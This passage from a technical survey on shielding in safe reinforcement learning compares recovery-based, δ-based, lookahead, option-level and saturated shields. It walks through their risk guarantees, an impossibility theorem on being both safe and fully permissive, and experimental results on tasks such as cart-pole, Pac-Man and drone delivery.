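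In the same experiment, Bastani trained the agent on runs of 200 steps and then let it control the cart for 1,000. The unshielded policy, which had been perfectly safe over 200 steps, spent almost all its time in unsafe states. Both shielded versions remained safe for the full run. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and exactly known, and the method for computing the invariant set also assumes that they are polynomial. The cart-pole's dynamics are not polynomial, so Bastani used a polynomial approximation, which means the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to the experiment.

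### Recovery under random disturbances

When the environment is random, a single simulated recovery shows only one possible outcome. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) simulates many recoveries with random disturbances and fits a box around the simulated states at each time step. The shield accepts an action if all the boxes lie within the safe states and the last one also lies within the invariant set. The backup policy plans a route to a resting point and corrects its course at each step.

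This gives a weaker guarantee than the one for deterministic systems. Let T be the length of the recovery, ε the probability that the disturbances carry the system outside a given box, and δ the probability that unlucky samples produce a box that is too small. If the present state is recoverable with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, then so is the next one, except with probability 2(T + 1)δ. The guarantee covers only one step. Li and Bastani explain that no guarantee for an unlimited time is possible under their assumptions, because the noise is unbounded and the disturbance at any step may be large enough to throw the system out of the safe states.

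Li and Bastani tested their shield on a cart-pole and two kinds of moving particle among obstacles, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each. The robust shield kept every run safe, while the version that ignored disturbances was only slightly safer than no shield. In the hardest task, the robust shield lowered the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%. These results are evidence about the implementation, which the theorem does not cover. To save time, Li and Bastani computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant set from simulated runs. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee.

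In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) remove both shortcuts. They prove that a set around each resting point is invariant, assuming that disturbances are bounded and the dynamics change smoothly. To check an action, the shield simulates a number of recoveries and accepts the action only if all of them succeed. This method counts successes instead of fitting boxes, and it can be more than 100 times faster than the robust version at the same confidence level.

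With bounded disturbances, a violation probability of exactly zero may be achievable, but a finite number of simulations cannot establish it. Bastani and colleagues instead prove, with a stated statistical confidence, that the total risk over an unlimited time stays below a chosen ε. They allow step t a risk of 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), and these risks add up to ε over all steps. The allowed risk shrinks quickly, so later checks need far more simulations. With a total risk of 1% and a confidence of 99%, a check needs 837 simulations at the first step and about 24 million at the hundredth. Bastani and colleagues expect practical implementations to allow the same risk at every step, which limits the risk of each step but not the total over an unlimited time.

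### Recovery when the dynamics are unknown

In the most recent work in this line, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (AAMAS 2026), Goodall and Belardinelli criticise all three versions. They object that earlier methods assume a known, deterministic environment, rely on heuristics that invalidate their guarantees, or need too many samples when the required level of safety is high. They calculate that, for a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step, the statistical version needs about 46,000 simulations for every check.

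Their own shield learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. For each step of the recovery from the current state, the shield calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. It permits the agent's action if the ellipsoids lie within the safe states and the recovery ends in the invariant set. Because the method doesn't use sampling, a stricter tolerance takes no extra time. On a cart-pole with 1,000 data points, checking a 100-step recovery took 6.5 seconds with this method and 116 seconds with 5,000 samples.

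The result is a risk limit that holds with a stated confidence. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, the probability of a violation in 200 steps should be at most 2%. (The paper gives the tolerance as 0.00001 in places, but its bounds, its default settings and its sample count all fit 0.0001.) The theorem has several premises:

- The backup policy is linear, and its invariant set is known in advance.
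- The dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in state or action cannot have an arbitrarily large effect.
- The learned model's error estimates are reliable with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The predicted states follow a distribution close enough to a normal one.

The first premise is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dynamics are unknown. In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup policies and invariant sets from the simulators' dynamics. An engineer working with an unknown system would have to get them another way. The observation noise is also Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so a controller that reacts to a badly wrong reading could in principle leave a set that is supposed to be invariant.

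Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last premise. It held at most of the steps they report for the cart-pole, but in the first obstacle task 13 of 21 predicted steps failed the tests, including the last nine. With 5,000 samples, such tests detect even small departures from normality, and they consider the departures mostly negligible. But a tolerance of one in 10,000 depends on the tails of the distribution, where a small departure can matter.

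The proof also seems to underestimate the risk. It applies the tolerance once to each check, although a recovery passes through many predicted states and each could fall outside its ellipsoid. Li and Bastani add up these probabilities, which gives their factor of T + 1. For the default recovery of 20 steps, doing the same would multiply the tolerance by 21 and raise the bound over 200 steps from 2% to 42%. The true risk may be far lower, but the theorem as proved does not show this.

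The measured results are much better than that. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with four other methods on ten tasks. Two of these were MPS and its dynamic variant, which ran without noise or disturbances because they assume a deterministic environment. The other two, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty (PPO-Lag), limit expected cost without a shield. The table gives the average return on four of the tasks at the end of training, over five runs. The three shielded methods had a measured safety probability of 1 on all ten tasks, so the table shows safety probabilities, in brackets, only for CPO and PPO-Lag.

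| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | Dynamic MPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart with a pole | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Driving a weak car uphill | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Passing an obstacle | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

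The Gaussian-process shield had the highest return among the perfectly safe methods, or tied for it, in seven of the ten tasks, but on the moving cart its return was about a fifth of CPO's. It was perfectly safe only at the end of training, with violations early on, before the learned model was reliable. These violations don't contradict the theorem, which assumes a reliable model.

The hopping robot shows how much the method depends on its invariant set. The robot has eleven state variables, and Goodall and Belardinelli could verify only a very small region around its upright resting position, using 256 simulated runs for each candidate region. From almost every other state, the shield could not confirm that the robot would recover, so it overrode the agent at every step. The score of 1,000 consists of one point for each step the robot stayed upright and includes no points for moving forward.

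## Limits on the risk of each step

When every available action carries some risk, a shield can still block actions that are much riskier than necessary. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) compare each action with the safest one in the same state.

### The δ-shield

For an action a in state s, let val(s, a) be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve after the agent takes a. The smallest of these values, optval(s), is the minimal risk of the state. The δ-shield permits a if

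δ × val(s, a) ≤ optval(s),

where engineers choose δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

On the ice in the grid example, where the minimal risk is 0.1, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits risks up to 0.2, so it blocks only the move south into the pit. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has at least one action available. A fixed limit can block every action, as a limit of 0.05 would on the ice.

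The comparison stops being useful where the minimal risk is zero, because the δ-shield then allows no risk at all for any positive δ, just like the shields in the previous section. At the start, for example, the robot can go north without risk, so optval is 0. Going east has a risk of 0.1, and the shield blocks it because δ × 0.1 is greater than 0 for every positive δ. If going north had a risk of one in a million instead, a δ of 0.00001 would let the robot step onto the ice, but the same δ would also let it jump from there into the pit.

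An additive variant, which Heck and colleagues use in their experiments, limits the difference instead of the ratio:

val(s, a) − optval(s) ≤ δ.

Here a larger δ allows more actions. With δ = 0.1, the shield lets the robot step onto the ice but not jump into the pit.

For stochastic policies, Heck and colleagues apply the test to the average risk of the whole proposed distribution. With an additive δ of 0.05, a robot that goes east from the start with probability 0.7 has an average risk of 0.07, so the shield restricts it to the safest actions. A robot that goes east with probability 0.5 passes. A shield that tests actions one at a time would block east in both cases.

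### Pac-Man and warehouse robots

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated how the ghosts move by counting their moves in small mazes. The safety abstraction leaves out the dots, which cuts the number of states in one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². This was still too many to analyse at once, so they computed risks over only the next ten steps, separately for each state and each ghost. The computation for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

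The table shows averages over 300 training episodes. A win or a loss is worth 500 points, a dot earns 10, and each step subtracts 1.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

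In a second experiment, a fork-lift robot delivered packages in a warehouse while avoiding other fork-lifts. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised the robot's success rate from 16% to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Both experiments used a simple learner that relied on only a few features of the scene, so the unshielded agent was a weak baseline. The shield's strictness also varied, because it lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress.

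With three or four ghosts, the shield could not keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, but treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, Pac-Man is trapped, but a separate calculation for each ghost would show an escape.

### Why small risks add up

The value val(s, a) assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after taking a. The shield doesn't enforce this, since it permits another risky action at the next step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability.

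Heck and colleagues show this with three states in a row. In the first two, the agent can move on safely or take an action with a 0.1 chance of disaster. In the third, it has to take a 0.1 risk. The minimal risk is therefore 0.1 in all three states, because an agent that plays safe takes only the last risk. In each of the first two states, the risky action has the value

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19,

which is less than twice the minimal risk, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits it both times. An agent that takes every risk reaches the bad state with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. One that chooses at random in the first two states has a risk of about 0.188.

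A fixed limit has the same problem. With a limit of 0.2, the shield allows both risky actions because each has a risk of 0.19, yet the total risk can reach 0.271. A stricter δ only slows the accumulation. With δ = 0.9, the shield still permits an extra risk of 0.012 at each step. 200 such steps before the last state bring the total risk to about 0.92, while the minimal risk is still 0.1.

If each step has an independent risk p, the risk over T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. A risk of 0.001 per step gives about 0.63 over 1,000 steps. Limiting the risk of each step to 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000, is enough to keep the total below 0.01.

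*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this idea to turn step limits into a limit on the total risk. Its shield accepts an action at step t only if taking it and then following a backup policy has a risk below ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. Every violation that follows an accepted action has a last accepted action before it, and the probability of a violation after that last action is at most its ε_t. The sum of the step limits therefore bounds the risk that the accepted actions introduce.

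Their theorem bounds the total risk by ε if the step limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. These conditions are too weak because the two risks can add up. Suppose ε is 0.1, the first step has a limit of 0 and the second a limit of 0.1. If the backup policy has an unavoidable risk of 0.09 on the first step and the shield accepts an action with a risk of 0.09 on the second, the total risk is about 0.17. Engineers can correct this by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from ε and dividing the rest among the steps.

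Dividing the total risk limit evenly among the steps is safe but often stricter than necessary, and Goodall and Belardinelli call it overly conservative. On the ice grid, a limit of 0.1 per ten-step episode becomes 0.01 per step, and the robot may never cross the ice.

### Shields with a short lookahead

Many shields calculate risk over only the next h steps, which keeps the computation manageable and lets them compare actions even in tasks that never end. The drawback is that harm can become unavoidable more than h steps before it happens.

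The braking car from the previous section needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 8 metres from the wall, a crash is certain. A shield that checks only the next half second detects no danger, because the braking car covers about 4.4 metres in that time. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the same failure with a robot that looks two cells ahead. The robot avoids one vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it to an unsafe state.

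The necessary lookahead varies widely between tasks. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), a lookahead of five steps was enough for trained agents to satisfy the simpler safety requirements in every test run, without retraining. One requirement in Bowling needed hundreds of frames, which was impractical because the method's computation grows exponentially with the lookahead. Goodall and Belardinelli's results for unknown environments assume that some finite lookahead reveals every action whose risk exceeds its limit. This assumption is plausible for a car with a known stopping distance, or for a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out.

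*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the effect of the lookahead. Its shield permits an action if the agent can then keep the risk over the next h steps below 5%, regardless of risks already taken. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the "gravity" task, it must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The table gives results for the final policies, averaged over 100 training runs.

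| Lookahead | Unsafe episodes, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, the shield made no difference until its lookahead reached 100 steps. Since it still allowed the dangerous road with a 75-step lookahead, most of the danger presumably lies near the end of that road. In the gravity task, each extension of the lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

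Even a lookahead that covers the whole episode does not guarantee that the 5% limit holds. In a third task, where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with such a lookahead. The shield often found no action within the limit and fell back on the safest ones. In all of these tasks, the shield also relied on estimated probabilities, which were another possible source of error.

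### Judging a whole manoeuvre

The logic shield of Yang and colleagues reweights actions by their estimated safety, which it usually computes only one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, November 2026) extended it to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The agent chooses among options instead of single actions.

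An option's safety score is the expected product of its steps' safety probabilities. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe scores 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, whereas a one-step shield would use only the first 0.99. The shield reweights the options by their scores.

Calculating the score exactly would require a model of the environment, so Ascari and colleagues train a critic to estimate it. After each observed step from s to s′, they move the critic's estimate for s towards

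P(safe | s, a) × [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × estimate for s′],

where β(s′) is the probability that the option ends at s′. The logic program supplies the first factor. If every option ends within N steps, they prove that the exact version of this update reaches the correct values after at most N rounds, whatever the starting estimates. The proof does not cover the errors of a neural network trained on samples.

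They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city, with ten training runs per setting. In one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it could fail to stop near pedestrians. Option shielding reduced violations during training by 98% with a pretrained critic and by 75% with a critic trained alongside the agent, compared with the one-step shield. Violations were also 99% and 79% lower than for an agent that used the same options and was penalized for violations, so the switch to options was probably not the main reason for the reduction. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, while the agent with option shielding solved the task.

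Any violations that occur while collecting data for the pretrained critic count against it. The method extends the lookahead only to the end of the current option, so an option can score 1 and still leave the agent at an intersection where every choice is dangerous. Risks also still add up from one option to the next. Ascari and colleagues took the options as given, assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, and tested only in LogiCity.

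### The practical case for local limits

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, introduces MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid tasks with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. The software generates a model of each task automatically and calculates the risk of every action once, before training. The shield permits actions whose risk is no higher than a fixed limit, and if no action meets that limit, it permits the least risky ones.

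In one task, the agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava, with a slip probability of 0.1. The experiments compared shields with limits of 0.01 and 0.001 against an unshielded agent, using five training runs for each. Both shields kept the agent away from the lava. If each slip moves the agent one tile towards the lava, a limit of 0.01 roughly means that it must take two slips in a row to reach it, and 0.001 means three. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. A few violations are to be expected with these shields, since even a correct limit of 0.001 per action allows accidents over a long training run.

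Local limits also take little computation to apply. The shield needs only the current state and a table of risks, and engineers can change δ without recalculating the table. On a drone model with 87,000 states, Heck and colleagues' δ-shields answered about 2,200 queries per second, including simulation time, and used less than 14 megabytes of extra memory. Calculating the minimal risks took under a second for each of their models. Even a poorly chosen lookahead can help, as in the gravity task, where six steps halved the share of unsafe episodes. However, local limits do not bound the total risk, and in several of Heck and colleagues' benchmarks the additive version exceeded the required risk limit.

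## Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with memory could track the risks an agent has already taken, which local limits don't account for. But Heck and colleagues proved in May 2026 that no shield, even one with memory, can both keep every agent within a risk limit and leave alone every agent that would have stayed within it anyway.

### Two demands on a shield

A shield in the framework takes as input the history and the agent's proposed distribution over actions. The history contains the past states, the past actions and the distributions that produced those actions. The shield can therefore distinguish an agent that went east on a coin toss from one that was certain to go east.

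A policy is safe if its probability of ever reaching a hazardous state is at most ν, the risk limit. Strong safety means that the shield makes every policy safe, even one designed to cause harm. Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes anything a safe policy proposes.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A shield that always imposes the safest actions is strongly safe, provided the minimal risk at the start is within the limit, and a shield that does nothing is strongly permissive. When the limit ν is zero, the shield from the deletion algorithm meets both requirements. The theorem concerns limits strictly between 0 and 1.

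### The two-branch example

An episode begins with a fair coin toss that sends the agent into a left or a right branch. There it takes one action, which is either harmless or fatal, and the episode ends. The risk limit is 0.5. An agent that doesn't randomise has four possible policies:

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
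| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

A strongly safe shield has to change the last policy in at least one branch. If it does so on the left, its only information is that the coin fell left and that the agent proposes the fatal action. The information is the same for an agent with the second policy, so the shield changes that agent's action too, although the second policy is safe. If the shield makes its change on the right, it interferes with the third policy in the same way. It can't act earlier, because the agent has no choice to make before the coin toss. Every strongly safe shield therefore alters some safe policy.

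Heck and colleagues adapt the example to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, the example works if the agent enters each branch with probability 0.1 and the episode otherwise ends harmlessly.

The proof holds even if the shield has unlimited computing power, a perfect model of the MDP, and a full record of the episode so far. The shield still has no information about how the agent would have behaved if the coin had fallen the other way. This matters because a risk limit applies to all possible episodes together, and the shield observes only one of them. With a limit of zero, the missing information is irrelevant, because a fatal action in one branch breaks the limit whatever the agent does in the other.

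The coin toss can also come from the agent instead of the environment. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. The shield can't change that first choice, since safe policies also begin with it, and the rest of the proof is the same. The difficulty disappears only if the agent and the environment are both deterministic. Then only one path is possible, its risk is 0 or 1, and any limit below 1 has the same effect as a limit of zero.

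Each way around the theorem changes the problem. A shield with access to the agent's whole policy could compute its total risk and intervene only if that exceeded the limit, but it would have to repeat the calculation whenever the agent learned something, and it would not work with an agent whose policy is hidden. Agents can also declare in advance how they divide their risk between branches, as in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some authors instead weaken the requirement that the shield be fully permissive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call their shield "minimally restrictive", meaning that the agent can still approach the best achievable reward as the model improves, but such a shield may still change some safe policies along the way.

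### Should a risk that came to nothing still count?

Könighofer and colleagues discuss a related design choice, using an example in which the probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1. A policy meets this limit if it takes a risky action B at most once. When the agent selects B in the second state, the shield could allow it because the agent can still act safely afterwards, allow it only if the agent has not already taken B, or forbid it.

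They choose the first option but acknowledge that the agent may then take B at every step and break the limit. In other models, forbidding B altogether would often leave no permitted action even where safe policies exist. They object to the second option because it tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and because it restricts agents for earlier risks "even when those risks were successfully averted".

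The limit applies to the probability of harm at the start of the episode, when the agent hasn't escaped anything yet. To enforce it over the whole episode, a shield has to count averted risks, even though the objection is right that a danger the agent has already escaped can't hurt it now. A shield that ignores averted risks in effect resets the limit at every step. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* leaves them out to keep the computation tractable.

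### Optimistic and pessimistic counting

To count risk along a path, a shield has to assume something about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all of them. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σₖ P(hₖ) × [Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ)]

The sum runs over the steps so far, including the one the agent is proposing. V_min(sₖ) is the minimal risk of the state at step k. Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) is the lowest risk still achievable, on average, if the agent draws its action from the distribution dₖ. The bracket is the extra risk the agent takes on at that step. P(hₖ) is the probability that an episode follows this path as far as step k. The shield permits a proposal if the incurred risk stays within ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it restricts the agent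 to the safest actions.

In the three-state example from the previous section, the agent faces two optional risks of 0.1, followed by an unavoidable one. With a limit of 0.2, it may incur 0.1 on top of the minimal risk.

Suppose the agent takes the risky action in the first state with probability 0.5. The lowest achievable risk becomes 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.045 and the shield permits the choice. In the second state, the agent always takes the risky action, which adds 0.09 to the risk there. If the agent arrived by the risky route, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, its incurred risk rises to 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855. If it arrived by the safe route, its incurred risk rises to 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Both values are below 0.1, so the shield permits the risky action on both routes. But the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2305, which is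 above the limit.

The total equals the minimal risk plus the extra risks on all routes: 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045. The optimistic shield adds up only the extra risks on the route the agent took. These can't exceed the extra risks on all routes, so the shield never interferes with a safe policy, which makes it strongly permissive. But its safety guarantee is weak. It ensures only that, at every point, the choices made so far fit at least one safe policy.

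The pessimistic shield is designed for the worst case on the other paths. Let V_max(s) be the highest probability of a violation from state s under any policy, which is 0.271 at the start of the example. The shield adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered this probability, again weighting each step by the probability of the path. Heck and colleagues call this total the incurred safety. The shield permits only the safest actions until the incurred safety reaches V_max(s₀) − ν, which is 0.071 here.

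For the agent that takes the first risk with probability 0.5, the worst-case risk falls from 0.271 to 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. Its incurred safety of 0.0405 is too low, so the shield intervenes. An agent that plays safe in the first state lowers the worst-case risk by 0.081 and may take any action in the second, for a total risk of at most 0.19. Taking the risk first and playing safe afterwards also has a total risk of 0.19, but the shield blocks it because, at the first step, it can't rule out that the agent will take the second risk too.

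The pessimistic shield is strongly safe because, once the incurred safety is high enough, even the worst behaviour everywhere else would keep the total risk within the limit. Its permissiveness guarantee is weak, meaning that it intervenes only if the choices so far also fit some unsafe policy. In the two-branch example, the optimistic shield permits the fatal action on both branches, which gives a risk of 1, while the pessimistic shield permits it on neither.

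The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues lacks even the weak guarantees. Suppose the risk limit is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and the agent has a single choice to make. If the two actions have risks of 0.1 and 0.15, the shield permits the second, which exceeds the limit. If the risks are 0 and 0.1, it blocks the second, although no policy could exceed the limit.

Both counting methods work poorly in long episodes. Every random event makes the exact path followed less probable, and later choices are weighted by that probability. After twenty fair coin tosses it is about one in a million, so a certain death at that point adds only about a millionth to the incurred risk. In a corridor task with a risk limit of 0.05, an agent acting at random had a risk of 0.733 without a shield and about 0.731 with the optimistic one. The pessimistic shield is too strict, because safe behaviour late in an episode counts for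 almost nothing. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it permitted practically the same choices as a shield that allows no risk.

### Saturated shields

Between these two extremes lie safe shields that permit as much as they can. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the two-branch example, there is one such shield for every number p between 0 and 1. It permits the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The highest possible risk is then 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5. (For the right branch, the formula in the paper caps the probability of the harmless action, γ. With p = 1 it would permit a certain fatal action on both sides, so it presumably means the fatal action, δ.)

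No value of p is better than the others in general. With p = 1, the agent is free on the left and must be harmless on the right, and with p = 0 it is the other way round. Someone has to decide where the agent may take risks. A shield that permitted everything that any of these shields permits would be the optimistic shield, which is not safe.

For any given safe policy, some saturated shield leaves it unchanged. The impossibility theorem only rules out a single shield that does this for all safe policies, so engineers who know roughly how an agent behaves can look for a shield that suits it. A saturated shield always exists, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one. For an MDP without loops, linear programming can compute one.

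### Building a shield from a log

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step. Their offline construction starts with the shield that permits only the safest actions, then works through a log of histories and the distribution the agent proposed after each.

1. Add the entry to the permitted choices, together with the earlier choices that lead to it.
2. Compute the highest risk of any policy the enlarged shield would allow. At each recorded history, such a policy may use any permitted distribution or the safest actions, and everywhere else it uses the safest actions.
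3. Keep the addition if this risk is at most ν, and discard it otherwise.

If the fatal choice on the left comes before the one on the right in the log of the two-branch example, the construction accepts the left choice, which brings the highest risk to 0.5, and rejects the right one, which would bring the risk to 1. If the entries come in the opposite order, it accepts the right choice instead. Every shield along the way is safe, and the final shield agrees with some saturated shield on all the entries in the log.

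The order of the log matters because the construction never withdraws a permission, so allowing a useless risk early can leave too little room for a valuable one later. Heck and colleagues suggest placing another shield in front to filter out poor choices. This seems particularly important for an agent still in training, because its early choices are close to random.

The online construction needs no log. It starts with the strictest shield, records what the agent proposes during an episode, and applies the same test to those proposals afterwards. The enlarged shield takes effect in the next episode. The agent can't take a new kind of risk the first time it proposes one, but every episode stays within the limit because its shield was fixed and safe before the episode began. Because the shield changes between episodes, the earlier argument that learning converges no longer applies.

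Updating the shield during an episode saves the agent from waiting for the next one, but it can be unsafe. In the two-branch example, suppose the coin falls left and the agent proposes the fatal action. Permitting this one choice gives a risk of 0.5, which passes the shield's test, so the shield allows it. If the coin falls right instead, the shield has no record of a fatal choice on the left, so the same test allows the fatal action there too. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the coin determines which one the agent gets, and the agent dies either way, so the combined procedure has a risk of 1.

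### When the shield sees only the sampled action

All of these shields receive the agent's whole distribution over actions. A neural network with a softmax output can supply this, but many systems pass on only the sampled action. The shield can then treat that action as if the agent had chosen it with probability 1.

A strongly safe shield remains strongly safe when the agent chooses its actions at random. The agent could draw an action for every possible history before the episode begins and then follow the resulting plan, and its behaviour would have the same probabilities. Each plan is a deterministic policy, so the shield holds the plan's risk to at most ν. The agent's overall risk is an average of these risks, so it can't exceed ν either.

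The agent loses the policies that are safe only as mixtures. On the ice grid with a risk limit of 0.05, a robot may toss a coin at the start, cross the ice on heads, and take the detour on tails. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and it earns 6.5 points on average. If the shield sees only the drawn action, it has to treat "east" as a certain crossing with a risk of 0.1 and block it. The robot then takes the detour every time and earns 6 points.

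*ProSh* makes the same point with a limit on expected cost, which is 0.5 in its example. The best policy that meets this limit chooses between two actions with equal probability, and its expected cost and expected reward are both 0.5. The path that begins with the first action has a total cost above 0.5, so a classical shield would block that action, as would any method that applies the limit to each path. *ProSh* therefore applies its shield to the distribution over actions before the agent samples one.

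Whether the policies lost to the stricter shield are worth having depends on the purpose of the limit. The operator of a thousand robots may care only about the average number of falls. A person riding a robot that has just drawn "east" faces a risk of 0.1, twice the stated limit, and would prefer the stricter shield. The guarantee for a shield that checks distributions also depends on the agent sampling from the distribution it reports. If a faulty random number generator made the robot draw "east" every time, its risk would be 0.1 although the shield had approved 0.05.

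### How much the shields permit in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four tasks. One was a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Two were drone deliveries, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states, in which the drone could crash into other drones. In the fourth, a power manager had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. Each task had a greedy agent that pursued reward and ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They tested each agent at three risk limits, for a total of 36 combinations. The minimal risk at the start was zero in every task.

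The table shows seven of these combinations. Each percentage is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted in the first 50 steps. The classical shield allows no risk, so its risk is always zero.

| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79.0% | 0.010; 79.2% |
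| Small delivery, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.000; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.4% | 0.100; 20.2% |
| Corridor, random | 0.2 | 0.733 | 11.6% | 0.000; 11.6% | 0.199; 19.0% | 0.200; 21.5% |
| Small delivery, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55.4% | 0.014; 100% | 0.009; 81.0% | 0.011; 85.5% |
| Small delivery, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 72.2% | 0.052; 83.9% | 0.000; 72.2% | 0.000; 72.2% |
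| Large delivery, greedy | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% | 0.200; 74.3% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the risk limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In power management with the greedy agent, it blocked nothing and left the risk at 0.479, almost fifty times the strictest limit, while the online and offline shields held the risk to 0.010. In the corridor, the δ-shield was often too strict, matching the classical shield, while the offline shield let the risk reach the limit and permitted ten times as many of the greedy agent's choices.

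The online shield's risks come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which missed some later violations. The optimistic shield blocked almost none of the greedy power manager's choices, yet simulation gave a risk of about 0.165 with this shield, while exact calculation gave 0.479 for the unshielded agent. The offline shield's risk of 0.010 also comes from exact calculation, so it is fairer to compare that figure with the δ-shield's 0.479.

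In eight combinations, the δ-shield stayed within the limit and permitted more than both the online and the offline shield. In six of these, the agent would have met the limit without any shield, so the δ-shield did not need to restrict it much. In the other two, shown in the last two rows of the table, the δ-shield greatly reduced the risk. The δ-shield did not guarantee in advance that the limit would be met, but an engineer could have checked these particular agents with a separate calculation.

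The constructed shields can restrict even an agent that is already safe. The timid delivery agent's own risk was 0.014, far below the limit of 0.2, yet the offline shield blocked about 15% of its choices. If the log had contained everything this agent might do, the construction would have accepted all of it, because the agent's risk was below the limit. The log held a million steps but was evidently missing many of the histories that arose in use.

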